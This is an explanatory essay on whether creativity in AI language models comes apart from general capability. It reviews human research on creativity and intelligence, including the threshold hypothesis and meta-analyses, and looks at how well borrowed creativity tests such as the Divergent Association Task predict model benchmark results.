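# Is creativity separable from general capability in AI systems?

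## What it would mean for creativity to come apart from general capability

Creativity is the ability to produce things that are both new and useful. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over whether it is part of general intelligence or a partly separate ability. The same question now applies to AI, especially to language models, the programs behind chatbots. As these models become more generally capable, their ideas, discoveries and strategies may or may not become more original at the same pace.

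GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, shows why the answer isn't obvious. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that the model solved an open research problem in mathematics in two of four attempts, after a stronger version, GPT-5.4 Pro, had solved it. But in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 forty separate times for ten words as different from each other as possible, and 39 of the forty lists included "quasar".

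Developers' safety policies call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, and several of these thresholds depend on the model doing something novel. Forecasters can use general test scores to predict when a model will reach those thresholds only if creativity rises with the scores.

### New and useful

The standard definition of creativity in psychology has two parts, which Kim and Runco call originality and effectiveness in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Both are required, so the definition excludes a random string of letters, which is almost certainly new but useless, and a correct answer copied from a textbook, which is useful but not new.

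An idea can be new to the person or system that has it, or new in history. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) treats this distinction as basic. A child who works out a known theorem unaided has been creative only in the personal sense. Even this kind of creativity is hard to establish in a language model, because the model learns from so much human writing that an idea that seems new may be recalled from its training data.

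Usefulness is partly a matter of taste. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) argued that correct new results in science are fairly easy to produce but interesting ones are hard, and that researchers judge interest partly by beauty and fashion. It also doubted that an AI would make an indisputable discovery any time soon. That forecast has aged badly, but the point about taste still holds. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem that GPT-5.4 solved, called the AI's solution exciting and plans to write it up for publication. But Epoch AI later removed the problem from its benchmark because it was less notable than the group wanted.

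Boden divides creativity into three kinds according to how the new idea comes about. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. A recent AI example is GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to problem 1196 on the list of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who saw in the solution a previously undescribed connection between the anatomy of integers (roughly, how whole numbers break into primes) and the theory of Markov processes (random processes whose next step depends only on their present state).

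*Exploring* stays inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought with its own mostly unspoken rules, such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. *Creativity in a Nutshell* compares it to driving with a map. A driver who turns off the motorway may find a village she never knew existed, though it was on the map all along. *Transforming* changes the rules of the space. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have proposed a ring for benzene. August Kekulé dropped that assumption, which opened up a new area of chemistry.

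Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is blurry, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that the old rules forbade. Transformation is awkward to test because somebody has to decide which changes are deep. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), the largest set of creativity tests for language models so far, lists it among the things that remain hard to assess. Most of the available results are therefore for combining and exploring. In 2009 Boden thought combining would be the hardest kind of creativity for computers, because apt combinations need a vast store of everyday knowledge, but language models have since acquired something like that store.

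Boden also holds that creativity is an aspect of intelligence in general, not a special faculty. I don't think this rules out separability, because two abilities can draw on the same memory and reasoning and still differ considerably in strength within a given person or model.

### General capability

General capability is whatever is common to a model's scores on many different tests. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying dimension, *g*, to explain this. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One dimension accounted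 for 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with a typical 40–60% in people. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, turns this common part into one number per model.

It is less clear what the number refers to. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistic, which summarizes how scores rise and fall together, from *g* as a cause, a single capacity that makes them do so. The statistic can be accurate even if no such capacity exists. Models have similar designs and learn from overlapping text, and later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, which would be enough to produce a strong general dimension. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant dimension often reflects little more than a model's size.

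General capability is not fixed either. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the leading dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later figure rests on four models, so it is only a hint. But if general capability is splitting into separate abilities, what it means for creativity to be separable from it also changes over time.

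### Five models and three tests

To illustrate the statistics, suppose five models take tests of mathematics, science and creativity, each scored out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Average of the two | Creativity | Creativity predicted from the average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 | +20 |
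| D | 70 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 75 | 50 | 60 | −10 |

A *correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1 (one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a perfect straight line). Mathematics and science correlate at 0.8 here, and creativity correlates at 0.6 with each.

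Squaring a correlation gives the *shared variance*, the fraction of the differences in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.6 therefore accounts for only 36% of the differences. The average of mathematics and science, which serves here as a crude capability index, correlates with creativity at 0.63 and so accounts for 40%.

The other 60% is in the last column, which shows each model's *residual*, the part of its score that general capability does not predict. The best straight line through these data predicts a creativity score of 50 for model C, which gets 70. Models D and E have the same average, so the line predicts the same score for both, but E scores ten points lower. Any evidence that creativity is separable in the statistical sense has to be in this column. But the column also includes error, because a test with too few questions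 or inconsistent marking produces large residuals that mean nothing. A residual therefore only counts as evidence if it appears again on a second test of the same ability.

*Factor analysis* takes all the correlations together and looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could reproduce them. Krakauer used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation as possible. For the three tests above, the first dimension accounts for 78% of the variation, yet in the same fifteen scores general capability leaves most of the differences in creativity unexplained. These findings are compatible because the 78% describes all three tests together, and creativity is one of the three, so it helps to define the dimension.

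For AGC-Bench, Beaty and colleagues ran 83 models on 67 sets of text tasks, grouped the tasks into six areas from brainstorming to humour, and found that one creativity factor, *c*, explained 81.5% of the variation in scores. This is good evidence that a model strong in one creative area tends to be strong in the rest, but it doesn't show whether *c* differs from *g*, because the analysis included only creativity tests.

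### Three senses of "separable"

Creativity is *statistically* separable from general capability if scores for the two diverge across models by more than noise would explain. Beaty and colleagues found that their overall creativity score correlated at 0.55 with a reasoning test built on letter puzzles in scrambled alphabets, and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The two tests therefore account for about 30% and 38% of the differences in how the models rank on creativity. Much of the rest could be independent of general capability, though probably less than these figures suggest, because a better index of capability than any single test would likely predict more. Other creativity tests track general capability far more closely. Schapiro and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between MMLU-Pro and a popular creative-writing leaderboard, which corresponds to about three quarters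 of the variance.

Creativity is *causally* separable from general capability if some intervention, such as a different instruction, a different setting or an extra stage of training, changes one but not the other. When Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective", scores on a set of idea-generation and writing tasks rose by 1.40 standard deviations (measured against how much the change varied between models). Switching on the reasoning mode of ten other models raised scores on the same tasks by 0.34. Creativity scores evidently respond to something other than extra reasoning. However, full causal separation would also require general capability scores to stay the same under the creative instruction, and an instruction may change what a model attempts more than what it can do.

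Settings can have a similar effect. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of GPT-4, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. Its score on the word-naming test went up, although what it had learned stayed the same. Training can also raise one sign of creativity while lowering another. In five pairs of models that Schapiro and colleagues compared, the versions trained to follow instructions scored higher on that test, on average, than those without this training, but used about a third as many distinct words across forty answers.

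Creativity is separable from general capability *over time* if the two grow at different rates. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-4 did not consistently beat older ones at word-naming, and GPT-4-turbo did notably worse than its predecessor. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Scores rose with size, but by less and less. Model size is only a rough proxy for release date. A flattening curve is also ambiguous, because general benchmarks flatten too once models approach full marks, so any comparison of growth rates depends on how both abilities are scored.

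None of these senses implies the others. A developer might release one model a year, with general scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 and creativity scores of 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48. The correlation is exactly 1 and every residual is zero, so the two are statistically inseparable, even though creativity is growing at a fifth of the speed. A change of instruction might also add 15 points to every model's creativity score and nothing to its general score. The correlation would still be 1, and someone who looked only at the released models would have no reason to suspect that creativity could be raised on its own.

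The two scores can also diverge widely among models released in the same year, as they do for the five in the table, while their yearly averages rise together. Model C's 20-point surplus might come from a peculiarity of its training text that nobody can identify or reproduce. The scores would then diverge even though no known intervention changes one without the other. A forecaster who has shown separability in one sense therefore still has to argue for it in the other two.

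Creativity may also consist of several separable abilities, which is one way to read the contrast in GPT-5.4. At least four are involved, and general capability need not affect them equally. Variety, or output diversity, is how much a model's answers differ when people repeat the same request. Judgment is the ability to tell which new ideas are good. Search with a checker means proposing answers until a reliable procedure, such as a test suite or a proof-verifying program, accepts one. Strategy means finding new plans against opponents or over a long task. The mathematics problem came with a checker, since Epoch AI could run the model's program and inspect its output. The word lists required variety across forty separate conversations, although "quasar" was a good answer within any one of them.

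## Creativity and intelligence in people

Most research on human creativity has studied something close to variety, the ability to come up with many different ideas. This is largely because the American psychologist J. P. Guilford argued from 1950 onward that intelligence tests overlooked it. These tests mostly ask for *convergent thinking*, finding the one answer that satisfies all the constraints. Inventors and writers also need *divergent thinking*, producing many different answers to an open question. In the Alternate Uses Task, which grew out of Guilford's work, people have a few minutes to list uses for an everyday object such as a shoe or an umbrella. Psychologists then count the ideas to get a *fluency* score, or rate how original they are.

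Guilford included divergent thinking as one group of abilities in his model of the intellect, and he objected that IQ scores left it out. John Carroll's later model, which many intelligence researchers now use, also includes it, as a narrow ability two levels below *g*. Whether divergent thinking is part of intelligence therefore depends partly on how one classifies abilities, but how well one predicts the other is an empirical question.

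### How strong is the correlation?

In the 1960s, creativity and intelligence seemed hardly related. Getzels and Jackson (1962) and Wallach and Kogan (1965) both treated intelligence and divergent thinking as distinct. Wallach and Kogan tested 151 children and presented the divergent-thinking tasks as games without time limits, because exam nerves could affect both kinds of score and inflate the correlation between them. The correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.09, which means that differences in one accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

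Measurement error explains some of this. If a test ranks the same children differently from one day to the next, its scores can't correlate strongly with anything. In 2008 the psychologist Paul Silvia reanalyzed Wallach and Kogan's data with a *latent-variable model*, which reduces this error by keeping only what several tests of each ability have in common. The correlation between creativity and intelligence rose to 0.22.

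A simpler correction needs only each test's *reliability*, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently it ranks the same people:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

With typical reliabilities of 0.78 for divergent thinking and 0.79 for intelligence, an observed correlation of 0.17 becomes 0.22.

The 0.17 comes from a well-known *meta-analysis*, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Kim (2005). Gerwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.25. The correction accounts for the whole increase. Without it, their figure for the years Kim covered was 0.19, and later studies gave much the same result.

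Two other meta-analyses defined creativity differently. *Cognitive ability and creativity* (Serban, Kepes and colleagues, 2023) included creative personality and creative products as well as creative thinking, and used only samples of adults. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) examined what people had accomplished. Most of its data came from a questionnaire that asks people about their record in ten fields, on a scale from no training to published work or awards.

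| Meta-analysis | What counts as creativity | Data | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerwig and colleagues | Divergent thinking | 112 studies, 34,610 people | about 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Serban and colleagues | Personality, thinking and products | 135 samples, 65,829 adults | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Achievements | 30 studies, 21,748 people | 0.16 | 0.21 |

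Serban and colleagues found the highest correlation partly because they defined creativity most broadly. They count convergent problem-solving, which overlaps with intelligence almost by definition, as a creative process. They also warn that one of the strongest correlations in their data probably arose because people rated themselves on both abilities. But even a correlation of 0.33 leaves about nine tenths of the variance in creativity unexplained.

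Single studies that use many tests and latent variables can find much higher correlations. Gerwig and colleagues cite one by Frith and colleagues (2020) that found 0.63. Published estimates of the shared variance therefore range from under 1% to about 40%, so anyone who quotes a correlation between intelligence and creativity should say how the researchers measured both.

### What moves the correlation

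How creativity is scored makes a large difference. Early researchers often gave a point for each idea that nobody else in the sample had produced. Silvia (2013) points out that a person's score then depends on who else took part, and that everyone's score falls as the sample grows. People who list many ideas also have more chances to produce a unique one, so the uniqueness score partly measures how many ideas they list. Gerwig and colleagues left out 444 correlations because of this problem. In the rest, intelligence correlated at 0.20 with the number of ideas and at 0.31 with their originality or quality.

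The correlation between intelligence and creativity depends on the combination of instructions and scoring. When researchers told people to be creative, the correlation was 0.34 if they rated originality and 0.17 if they only counted ideas. A plausible explanation is that someone trying to be original has to reject the obvious answers and search memory deliberately, which requires the kind of mental control that intelligence tests also measure. If so, the correlation rises as the task gets closer to the standard definition of creativity, and the early findings that the two were nearly independent are partly due to tests that mostly measured how much people wrote down.

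The setting has an even larger effect. In studies that presented divergent thinking as a game, as Wallach and Kogan did, the correlation was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In studies that presented it as a test, it was 0.27. Wallach and Kogan's supporters can argue that tests inflate the correlation because speed and nerves affect both scores. But games may lower it, because some people don't try very hard when nobody is evaluating them. The game-like studies also tended to drop the time limit, and Gerwig and colleagues could not tell whether the presentation or the time limit was responsible.

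A narrow range of ability also lowers correlations, because intelligence predicts little among people with nearly identical IQs. About three quarters of the samples in the same meta-analysis consisted of school or university students, and university students in particular vary less in intelligence than the general population. This statistical effect is also a serious problem for the most famous claim in the field.

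### The threshold hypothesis

The *threshold hypothesis* is the claim that intelligence predicts creativity only up to a threshold, often put at an IQ of 120. About one person in eleven scores above that. If the hypothesis were true, extra intelligence would help most people be more creative, but not those already above the threshold.

Researchers usually credit the threshold hypothesis to Guilford. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that this is a misreading. Guilford wrote that a high IQ is "almost a necessary condition" for a high level of divergent thinking, but not a sufficient one. The difference between the two claims is easiest to see on a scatter plot with IQ on the horizontal axis, creativity on the vertical axis, and one dot for each person.

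If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity, the points on a plot of creativity against IQ fill a triangle, because nobody with a low IQ is highly creative and many people with high IQs aren't either. If, for example, the highest creativity score a person can reach is their IQ minus 60, and scores are spread evenly between zero and that ceiling, the average score is 20 at an IQ of 100, 30 at 120 and 40 at 140. The average rises just as fast above 120 as below it, so there is no threshold above which a higher IQ no longer raises average creativity.

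Under the threshold hypothesis, the dots follow a line that rises until an IQ of 120 and then stays flat. Suppose the average creativity score rises from 30 at an IQ of 80 to 50 at an IQ of 120 and then stays at 50, with individuals scattered up to 25 points on either side. Someone with an IQ of 80 can then score 55, above the average for people with an IQ of 140. The top left corner has plenty of dots, and a low IQ rules out very little. One can therefore accept either Guilford's claim or the threshold hypothesis while rejecting the other.

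Guilford did reject it. He and a colleague, Christensen, plotted IQ against scores on many divergent-thinking tests. Of the 25 plots for tasks about the meaning of words, 20 were roughly triangular, but the average score rose gradually with IQ, without a break.

### Looking for a kink

The oldest way to test the threshold hypothesis is to split a sample at an IQ of 120 and compute the correlation between IQ and creativity in each half. Weiss and colleagues object that this method finds thresholds too easily. If IQ and creativity follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation with an overall correlation of 0.25, the correlation is 0.21 among people below 120 and only 0.10 among people above it. The correlation drops because IQs vary less in the upper group. It drops more steeply, from about 0.5 to about 0.15, in the triangular population described above, which also has no kink. The correlation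 should therefore be lower above 120 even if the threshold hypothesis is false.

*Segmented regression* is better. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tries out many positions for the breakpoint, and tests whether the slopes on either side differ by more than chance would produce. A narrow range of IQs makes a slope harder to estimate but doesn't make it systematically flatter. In 2013 Emanuel Jauk and colleagues at the University of Graz applied the method to 297 adults and found a different breakpoint for each measure:

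| Measure of creativity | IQ at the breakpoint |
|---|---|
| Number of ideas | about 85 |
| Having two original ideas | about 100 |
| Having many original ideas | about 120 |
| Creative achievement | none found |

The study counts as support for the threshold hypothesis, and one of its breakpoints was at an IQ of 120. But the breakpoint varied by 35 points depending on the measure, and there was no breakpoint for real accomplishments. It's hard to see how a general change in the role of intelligence at 120 could produce this pattern. Perhaps each task has a point at which other things begin to matter more, and that point is higher for harder tasks.

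Weiss and colleagues listed nine earlier studies, five of which reported a threshold and four of which did not. Two of the four had deliberately included many gifted children, which should have made a threshold easier to see. Weiss and colleagues then reanalyzed data from two earlier studies, one of 456 Austrian adolescents and young adults and one of 438 adults, with three methods that avoid splitting people into groups. None of the methods showed a threshold, and the researchers recommend giving up the idea.

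That recommendation goes a little further than the data support. Only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other had IQs above 120. With so few, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.3 in either direction, so the analysis could easily have missed a real flattening at the top. *Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?* (2024), which found no significant breakpoint for total IQ, helps somewhat because 238 of the 854 children in its data had IQs above 130.

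The largest test so far found a breakpoint at a lower IQ than the traditional hypothesis predicts. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, analyzed 9,358 students in Hong Kong, about half of whom had IQs above 120. A breakpoint at 120 was not statistically significant, and the best-fitting one was at 102. Below 102, ten extra IQ points were associated with one extra idea on the Alternate Uses Task, compared with about 0.3 of an idea above it. The breakpoint fell with age, from around 110 in children under ten to around 95 in the oldest students.

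Chiang and colleagues compared a bent line with a straight one, and by their criterion the bent line fitted only slightly better. They also counted ideas without rating them, and the number of ideas is the measure that intelligence influences least. It is reasonable to conclude that nothing special happens at an IQ of 120. The benefit of intelligence may shrink as intelligence rises, at least for producing many ideas, but there is no good evidence that it stops.

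### Is intelligence necessary?

Guilford's own claim has more support, though how much more is debatable. *Necessary condition analysis* tests it by drawing a ceiling line over the points in a scatter plot of IQ and creativity, then measuring the empty area above the line, in the corner where IQ is low and creativity is high. The larger this area, the more a low IQ appears to limit creativity. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) applied this method to eight studies with 12,255 people in total and found the empty corner in all of them.

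The method can detect a relation that an ordinary correlation misses. *Intelligence in childhood and creative achievements in middle-age* (Karwowski, Kaufman and colleagues, 2017) used data on people from Warsaw who took intelligence tests at 11 or 13 and reported their creative achievements at 52. The correlations were only 0.05 for the 1,594 people tested at 11 and 0.09 for the 255 tested at 13. Yet hardly anyone with a low childhood score reported high creative achievement. This limit was stricter in science, invention and writing than in music, dance or cooking.

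A corner can also be empty by chance. If 2% of people have very low IQs, 2% have very high creative achievement, and the two are unrelated, we would expect fewer than one person in a sample of 1,594 to have both. Because both are rare, an empty corner is weak evidence unless the researchers show that chance alone would have put more people there. Weiss and colleagues similarly object that the method doesn't account for sampling error and that a few unusual people can change the result.

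The data they reanalyzed also give little support to Guilford's triangle. If the triangle were right, creativity scores would vary more at high IQs than at low ones, but in both samples they varied about as much at either end. Original work in physics, for example, seems very likely to require some minimum intelligence, because one has to learn physics first. It is much less certain that creativity in general has such a minimum, so forecasters should not rely on the human evidence to argue that dangerous creativity in AI requires a minimum level of general capability.

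### People at the very top

If the threshold hypothesis is right, differences in intelligence within the top 1% should have no bearing on creativity, because that group begins at an IQ of about 135, far above the supposed threshold. American researchers have tested this by following people in this group for decades. They gave them a college admission test at about age 13, when it was hard enough to separate the very able from the extraordinarily able, and later counted their patents and publications.

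Both still rose with the test scores. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found this even among people with similar degrees, which makes it less likely that the top scorers did better merely because they had better credentials. Benedek, Jauk and colleagues (2014) cite that study and one by Robertson and colleagues (2010) as evidence that intelligence matters for creative achievement across the whole range of IQ.

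The studies are strong evidence against a threshold, although patents and papers are an imperfect measure of creativity. They also reflect persistence and productivity, and the results apply more to science and technology than to the arts. But unlike a list of uses for a shoe, they were accepted as new by examiners or reviewers.

They are consistent with the correlation of only 0.16 between intelligence and achievement, because a weak correlation can make a large difference at the extremes. If intelligence and creative achievement both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.16, a person with an IQ of 145 would be about three times as likely as a person with an IQ of 100 to be in the top 1% for achievement, though the chance would still be only about 3%. The estimate is probably lower because Karwowski and colleagues excluded studies of gifted students from their meta-analysis, and because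 the people in it were 27 years old on average, which is early for most creative careers.

### Personality and knowledge

Karwowski and colleagues stress that an intelligence test takes minutes, whereas creative achievement can take decades. In that time, motivation, opportunity and other people's reactions can affect what a person achieves, and many highly intelligent people never try to do anything creative.

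The personality trait psychologists mention most often in this connection is *openness to experience*, meaning curiosity and an appetite for new ideas. In Jauk's data, personality predicted creativity better among people above the IQ breakpoint. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* proposes that the value of intelligence depends on such traits, especially openness, so the same IQ may lead to more creative work in one person than in another. This is plausible, but Weiss and colleagues complain that each such condition gives researchers another way to search their data until they find a threshold.

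The role of knowledge in creativity is somewhat unclear. Intelligence researchers distinguish *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from *crystallized* intelligence, which is mostly acquired knowledge. Gerwig and colleagues found that divergent thinking correlates about equally with fluid (0.23) and crystallized intelligence (0.28). Crystallized intelligence correlated more weakly with creative achievement (0.11), though only seven studies had measured this.

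Knowledge may still matter, because a vocabulary test measures what educated people in general know, whereas a chemist needs to know chemistry. Intelligence helps people acquire such expertise, but Karwowski and colleagues suggest that once they have it, IQ adds little to predictions of how much they will achieve. Intelligence also correlated more strongly with achievement in science (0.19) than in the arts (0.09) or in everyday pursuits such as cooking and sport (0.06). Creativity is therefore likely to be more separable from intelligence in dancers than in biochemists.

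### What can't be carried over to models

The correlations between creativity and intelligence in people are not estimates of what researchers should find in AI, because a correlation depends on the population measured and grows when its members differ more in ability. Language models differ enormously, from small programs that can barely hold a conversation to systems that prove new theorems. Just as a narrow range of ability weakens the correlation among university students, this wide range can make creativity and general capability look strongly correlated across models, even if they would look weakly correlated among models of similar strength.

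An IQ of 120 also has no equivalent on a capability index, because IQ ranks a person against others of the same age, and 120 means scoring higher than about 91% of them. Fluency, the number of ideas produced, is informative when a person has two minutes to write, but it is uninformative for a model, which can keep listing uses for a shoe for as long as it runs.

Some of the factors that separate intelligence from creative achievement in people are absent or different in models. A brilliant person may prefer a quiet life to a research career, while a model usually works on whatever its users ask for. People spend years learning one field and rarely master several. A model has read about nearly every field, so a lack of knowledge is less likely to limit its creativity. Whatever does limit it may not be usefully described as a lack of openness.

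The human evidence is also almost entirely about statistical separability. Psychologists can change the instructions or the setting of a test, but they can't give someone another 20 IQ points and see whether the person becomes more original. An AI developer, by contrast, can train two versions of a model that differ in one respect and compare their general capability and creativity.

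## Whether human creativity tests measure creativity in language models

That comparison needs a test that measures creativity in models. Most researchers have borrowed one from psychology, because the human tests are short and thousands of people have already taken them. But a test that has *construct validity* for people, meaning that it measures the quality it is named for, may lack it for machines. Psychologists learn something about a person's intelligence from how many digits they can repeat. As Schapiro and colleagues point out, the same test would be inappropriate for a machine, because working memory doesn't limit a machine's intelligence in the same way.

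### Three borrowed tests

In the Alternate Uses Task, models list uses for an object, as people do. Trained raters usually score each idea from 1 to 5 on how uncommon, far-fetched and clever it is. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026), a student in the more creative half of the sample suggested using a fork as a bridge in an anthill, and one in the less creative half suggested painting with it.

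The *Divergent Association Task* is the word-naming test on which GPT-5.4 kept answering "quasar". The ten words must be nouns, and a program calculates how far apart their meanings are. For this it needs *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words, which another program has derived from the way words occur together in a very large amount of text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 for words with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With n words, the score is

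score = 100 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × the sum of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all i ≠ j

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the embeddings of two different words in the list. In other words, it is the average distance between pairs, multiplied by 100. Usually only the first seven valid nouns count.

Suppose someone answers with just three words, "cat", "dog" and "volcano", and the cosines are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.15 for cat and volcano, and 0.10 for dog and volcano. The distances are then 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, which average 0.65, so the score is 65. If the person replaces "dog" with "treaty", and "treaty" has a cosine of 0.05 with each of the other two words, the score rises to about 92.

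The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking, because each question has one right answer. Given "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the person or model has to find "cheese", which forms a familiar phrase with each.

### Models against people

Language models scored better than people in early comparisons. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared GPT-4 with 151 people on that test, the Alternate Uses Task and a test about the consequences of imaginary events. GPT-4's answers were more original and more detailed.

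Models did less well in the largest comparison, in which Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used Divergent Association Task scores from 100,000 people and 500 answers from each model. GPT-4 beat the human average and Gemini Pro roughly matched it. But even at the highest temperature, GPT-4's average score of 85.6 exceeded only 72% of the human scores, well short of 96%. The researchers also tested a wider set of models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people.

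*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) finds the literature contradictory and suggests that differences in method may be the reason. The comparison with the top half illustrates the problem, because it sets the best 50,000 human answers, some of which were probably lucky, against all of a model's answers. If the researchers had kept only the best half of each model's 500 lists, the models would have scored higher too.

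Newer models have probably closed the gap. Schapiro and colleagues report an average of 91.7 for GPT-5.4 and 91.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. People averaged 78.4 in one large sample and 80.9 in the sample of 26,585 that Zhuo and colleagues used as a benchmark. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top half of people averaged about 84 in the first sample and 86 in the second, and a typical GPT-5.4 answer would rank in the top 2% of the first and the top 5% of the second.

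The best person still scored slightly higher than the best model on richer tasks in 2026. Beaty and colleagues gave 201 people and 80 models the same five tasks, which included design problems, metaphors and short stories, and scored the answers for novelty and diversity. The top person reached 0.65 on a standardized scale, and the top model, Kimi K2, reached 0.53. This lead is weak evidence that people are better at these tasks, because the larger group had more chances to produce an exceptional score.

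### High scores without creativity

It is easy to write a program that beats both people and models at the Divergent Association Task. Schapiro and colleagues gave one a vocabulary of about 42,000 nouns. It picks the first word at random, then repeatedly adds whichever word is least similar, on average, to those already on the list. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for the 55 language models in the study. (The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks, because the researchers averaged the models' scores over three sets of embeddings and had human scores for only one.)

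Even randomly chosen words score well on the test. For *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew 500 lists of ten random nouns from a dictionary database. Under their preferred embeddings, no family of models beat these lists at any temperature. They conclude that the test is invalid for language models because it rewards novelty without measuring whether the words are appropriate to anything.

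I think this conclusion is too quick. A pocket calculator gets full marks on an arithmetic test, but we can still use the test to find out which children are good at arithmetic. People can't compare 42,000 words in their heads, so they have to get a high score in some other way. Nobody knows how language models do it. A model might have memorized a good list, learned something like the program above, or become good at connecting distant ideas in general. Only in the last case should we expect a high score to go with creative work, and researchers can check whether it does.

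### Do the tests predict creative work?

Schapiro and colleagues checked this by giving 55 models from ten providers the Divergent Association Task, the Remote Associates Test and two newer tests. In one, PACE, the model produces chains of 20 words, associating each word with the one before, and the score depends on how far the chain wanders in meaning. The other is the *Conditional* Divergent Association Task, which Nakajima and colleagues designed to test appropriateness as well. The model must give ten words that differ from each other but also relate to a cue such as "rock".

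The researchers then compared the scores with the models' results on seven benchmarks. Three of these test creative writing. On Arena, users submit prompts and vote between two models' responses. On EQ-Bench, an AI model compares the models' writing. On Mazur, a panel of AI models grades short stories that must include certain characters, objects and ideas. Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure output diversity. Kombine tests whether a model can combine unrelated concepts, and LiveIdeaBench tests whether it can propose research ideas from a single keyword.

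A creativity test could correlate with a benchmark simply because capable models do well on both. The researchers therefore also calculated a *semi-partial correlation*. They predicted each benchmark score from the model's score on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, and correlated the creativity test with the residual. In the table, the first number is the raw correlation and the second is the semi-partial correlation. Bold marks semi-partial correlations that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

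| Benchmark | Models | Divergent Association | PACE | Conditional Divergent Association | Remote Associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (writing) | 54 | 0.49 / **0.39** | 0.71 / **0.41** | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench (writing) | 35 | 0.76 / **0.53** | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.08 |
| Mazur (writing) | 21 | 0.61 / **0.68** | 0.76 / **0.52** | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
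| Hivemind (diversity) | 25 | 0.30 / −0.01 | −0.05 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.31 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench (diversity) | 27 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.25 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Kombine (combining) | 20 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.70 / 0.22 | −0.06 / −0.26 | 0.58 / 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench (research ideas) | 28 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.05 / −0.04 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

The number of models is for the raw correlations. Some adjusted ones rest on fewer, because not every model has an MMLU-Pro score.

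The Remote Associates Test turns out to be mostly a measure of general capability. It predicts Arena scores better than the Divergent Association Task does until the adjustment, which reduces its correlation from 0.62 to 0.15. The arithmetic behind this is

adjusted correlation = (v − aR) ÷ √(1 − R²)

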